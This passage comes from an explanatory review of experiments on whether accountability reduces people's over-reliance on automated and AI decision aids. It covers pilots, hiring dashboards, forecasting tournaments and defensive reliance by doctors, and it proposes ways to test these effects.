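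The same group's earlier reports are weaker evidence because they compare people who felt accountable with people who did not, regardless of what the researchers had told them. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern in two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. People who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

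The accountability that researchers imposed on the pilots did not significantly affect their performance. A benefit appeared only in a later analysis that grouped pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Pilots who are careful by temperament may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is accountable would not make him check more.

An invented example shows how large such a misleading difference could be. Suppose feeling accountable has no effect on how many errors pilots miss. Of 40 pilots, 20 are careful and miss 10% of errors, while the other 20 miss 40%. Sixteen of the careful pilots say they felt accountable, compared with six of the others. The pilots who felt accountable will then miss 18% of errors on average, and the rest will miss 33%. If the researchers persuaded all 40 that they were accountable, the group's average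 would stay at 25%.

Accountability may still be useful despite the result with pilots. Airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, and they may bring that attitude into the simulator, so the experimenter's instructions add little. This explanation would offer some support for professional codes as a whole, but it would also suggest that employers can't improve checking much by reminding professionals of their duties.

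### Less reliable aids and job applications

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students search images for targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

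The experiment was small, with about 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability if the groups were equal. It is also unclear how accountability helped. The students may have checked the aid's advice more carefully, or they may have ignored it and searched for themselves. Ignoring the advice is a good strategy when the aid is wrong 40% of the time, but not when it is reliable.

Kupfer and colleagues' experiment measured checking and decision quality separately. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, played a human resources professional using an AI dashboard. In each of two tasks, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants for a job. The researchers had planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could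 find these errors only by opening the pages on the applicants' backgrounds.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three sets of instructions. One group read general information about the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors, so it was essential to verify the assessments. The third read the general information and a notice that European data protection law required them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that read only the general information.

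| | General information | Warning about errors | Notice of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Detailed background pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Detailed background pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
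| Own rating of decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

The notice of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on the choice of applicants, but it did make people feel more responsible. When asked whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, they gave an average answer of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the group given general information. An organisation that used a survey like this to evaluate a briefing on legal duties could therefore conclude that the briefing had worked even if it had not changed people's behaviour.

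The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking but did not significantly improve the choices either. In the second task, it significantly increased only how much people looked at transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not reveal the planted errors. People who received the warning rated their own decisions more highly. Kupfer and colleagues conclude that organisations should tell decision-makers about errors to improve decision quality, but this goes beyond their results, because only self-rated quality improved. Part of that rating came from questions about whether people had checked the dashboard and considered all the information.

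People who checked more did choose better applicants. In the first task, the correlation between the number of detailed pages opened and the number of suitable applicants chosen was 0.49. As with the pilots, this may only mean that conscientious people both check more and choose better.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of the notice. In the first task, the published 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 fewer detailed pages to 8.2 more, and an increase of 8.2 would nearly double the amount of checking. All three groups also chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. Still, the result fits Skitka's finding that telling students they must check made no significant difference.

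### Answering for the outcome or the process

One explanation that Kupfer and colleagues offer is that accountability works when people must justify how they decide (process accountability), but not when they must justify the result (outcome accountability). For example, a radiologist is accountable for outcomes if she must explain every missed tumour, and for process if she must show that she examined each image before opening the AI's marks.

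This distinction doesn't explain the personnel experiment very well. The notice told people they were responsible for the decision, but it also said they would answer questions about their reasoning, which is process accountability. A more convincing explanation, also from the researchers, is that people in an experiment expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group probably felt somewhat accountable too.

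Laboratory research on people's judgement has generally favoured process accountability over accountability for results. Being accountable for results can make people anxious or unwilling to abandon a failing plan, and it gives them no guidance on how to do better. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks, in which following good practice fairly reliably produces a good result.

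Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of accountability for much longer, in a forecasting tournament that did not involve automation. More than a thousand people, randomly assigned to different kinds of accountability, forecast world events over ten months. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and people could change their forecasts as events unfolded.

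People in the process group were accountable for how well they followed guidelines, such as one to consider how often similar events had happened in the past. The outcome group received the same guidelines but was accountable only for accuracy. A hybrid group was accountable for both, and a control group for neither.

Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability, and the gap grew over time. Chang and colleagues had predicted this because people who answer for their method tend to stick to standard practice, which protects them from criticism even when it stops working. However, forecasters under process accountability were better at explaining their thinking in ways that helped others make better forecasts. Forecasters under hybrid accountability, which combined the two, were more accurate than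 those under process accountability alone and better at sharing knowledge than those under outcome accountability alone.

These findings apply to AI in one respect. Updates change the errors a model makes, so a person who is accountable only for completing last year's checklist may keep looking for mistakes the model no longer makes. But unlike forecasters, who eventually learn whether the missile test took place, people who approve AI outputs often never find out about the errors they missed, and an employer cannot hold them accountable for outcomes that nobody observes.

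Outcome accountability can also be unfair when errors are rare, even if all of them come to light. Suppose two reviewers each receive two wrong outputs a month, and one catches 80% of errors while the other catches 40%. In about a third of months, the worse reviewer will miss no more errors than the better one, so their manager could reward the wrong person. With 20 planted errors each, the chance of this falls below 1%, which makes outcome accountability much fairer.

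Process accountability depends on knowing what people did. The pilots in the simulator study often "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A professional who explains a decision weeks later may similarly, and sincerely, describe a check that never happened. A short reason written at the time of the decision is better evidence than a later explanation.

### Following the AI for cover

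Accountability can also increase over-reliance if people find it easier to defend a mistake that the AI recommended. This could be called defensive reliance, by analogy with defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests or treatments partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Following an AI system's diagnosis can be rational for a doctor even when it is bad for the patient. Suppose the two disagree, and the doctor thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and the AI has a 30% chance. She expects a mistake to cost her £50,000 if she overruled the AI, because a lawyer will ask why she ignored it, but only £20,000 if she followed it. Overruling the AI therefore costs her £20,000 on average (40% of £50,000), and following it costs £14,000 (70% of £20,000). She is better off following the AI, although she thinks her own diagnosis is twice as likely to be right. If both mistakes cost her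 £50,000, following the AI would cost £35,000 on average, and she would do better to trust her own judgement.

Doctors seem to think about such risks. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, one of whom said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability." Another worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation might affect their liability. If hospital guidelines began to endorse an AI system, agreeing with it could offer the same protection. The interviews cannot show how often such worries change a diagnosis.

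*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical emergencies, argues that if overruling the AI increases a doctor's liability, the system takes away some of her authority without taking on any responsibility. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, mentions that people may over-rely on AI because they want to avoid responsibility for a decision, though it did not set out to test this.

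Fear of blame can also make people avoid AI. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), one participant said that judges may hesitate to rely on AI tools because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later run for office. Whether accountability makes people rely on AI too much or too little therefore depends partly on which mistake they expect to be punished for.

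Even an audience with no power over people can distort their decisions. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images over 50 rounds with advice from an AI system. They cared how someone they had only recently met would see their choices, and this affected their decisions even when it made them do the task less well. According to the paper, such concerns could plausibly push people towards the AI's advice or away from it. A manager who watches staff more closely may therefore get decisions that look good to the manager but are not always the most accurate.

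An experiment could test defensive reliance directly by varying which errors people have to justify. One group would justify every error, and the other only errors made after overruling the AI. If the second group followed more wrong advice, the difference could not come from accountability making people more careful in general.

### Experiments compared with real consequences

These experiments do not show whether a severe but unlikely and distant penalty changes everyday checking more than a mild, certain and immediate one. A psychology student in such an experiment expects to answer a few questions about her reasoning within half an hour. A doctor who accepts a wrong output has much more to lose, including her licence, but she may never hear about the error, or may hear about it from a lawyer three years later.

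The researcher's presence may also matter. Wilkins notes that earlier studies had an authority figure in the room, unlike most workplaces. He had 40 people play a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. He told half that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the scores of both the player and the automated partner, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This suggests that accountability can affect behaviour with nobody watching. However, Wilkins tested 11 outcomes and found differences in only three, which were related. People who think nobody is collecting data may also just take the game less seriously.

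Wilkins adds that no one knows how long the effects of accountability last. A yearly audit of a hospital might improve checking for a week or for the whole year. A hospital could find out by telling a random half of its teams to expect regular audits, planting errors in every team's AI outputs, and comparing the two groups' rates of over-reliance and under-reliance each month.

Professionals also usually know what the people judging them want to hear. According to a 1999 review that Wilkins cites, accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience's views. An employee who must justify her decisions to a manager who championed the new AI system knows which answer will please him, so she may defend the AI's answer instead of testing it. Answering to an outside auditor with no stake in the system would be closer to the conditions in which accountability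 has worked.

Participants in these experiments had to do the task they were given, but professionals can respond to a threat of punishment by changing what they use AI for. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, people working in healthcare said it was easier to consider AI for administrative and other low-stakes work than for decisions that affect patients. If heavier penalties led professionals to shift their use of AI from patient decisions to low-stakes work, harmful errors could fall even though nobody had become better at checking AI outputs. Patients would also lose good advice from AI in the cases where they need it most.
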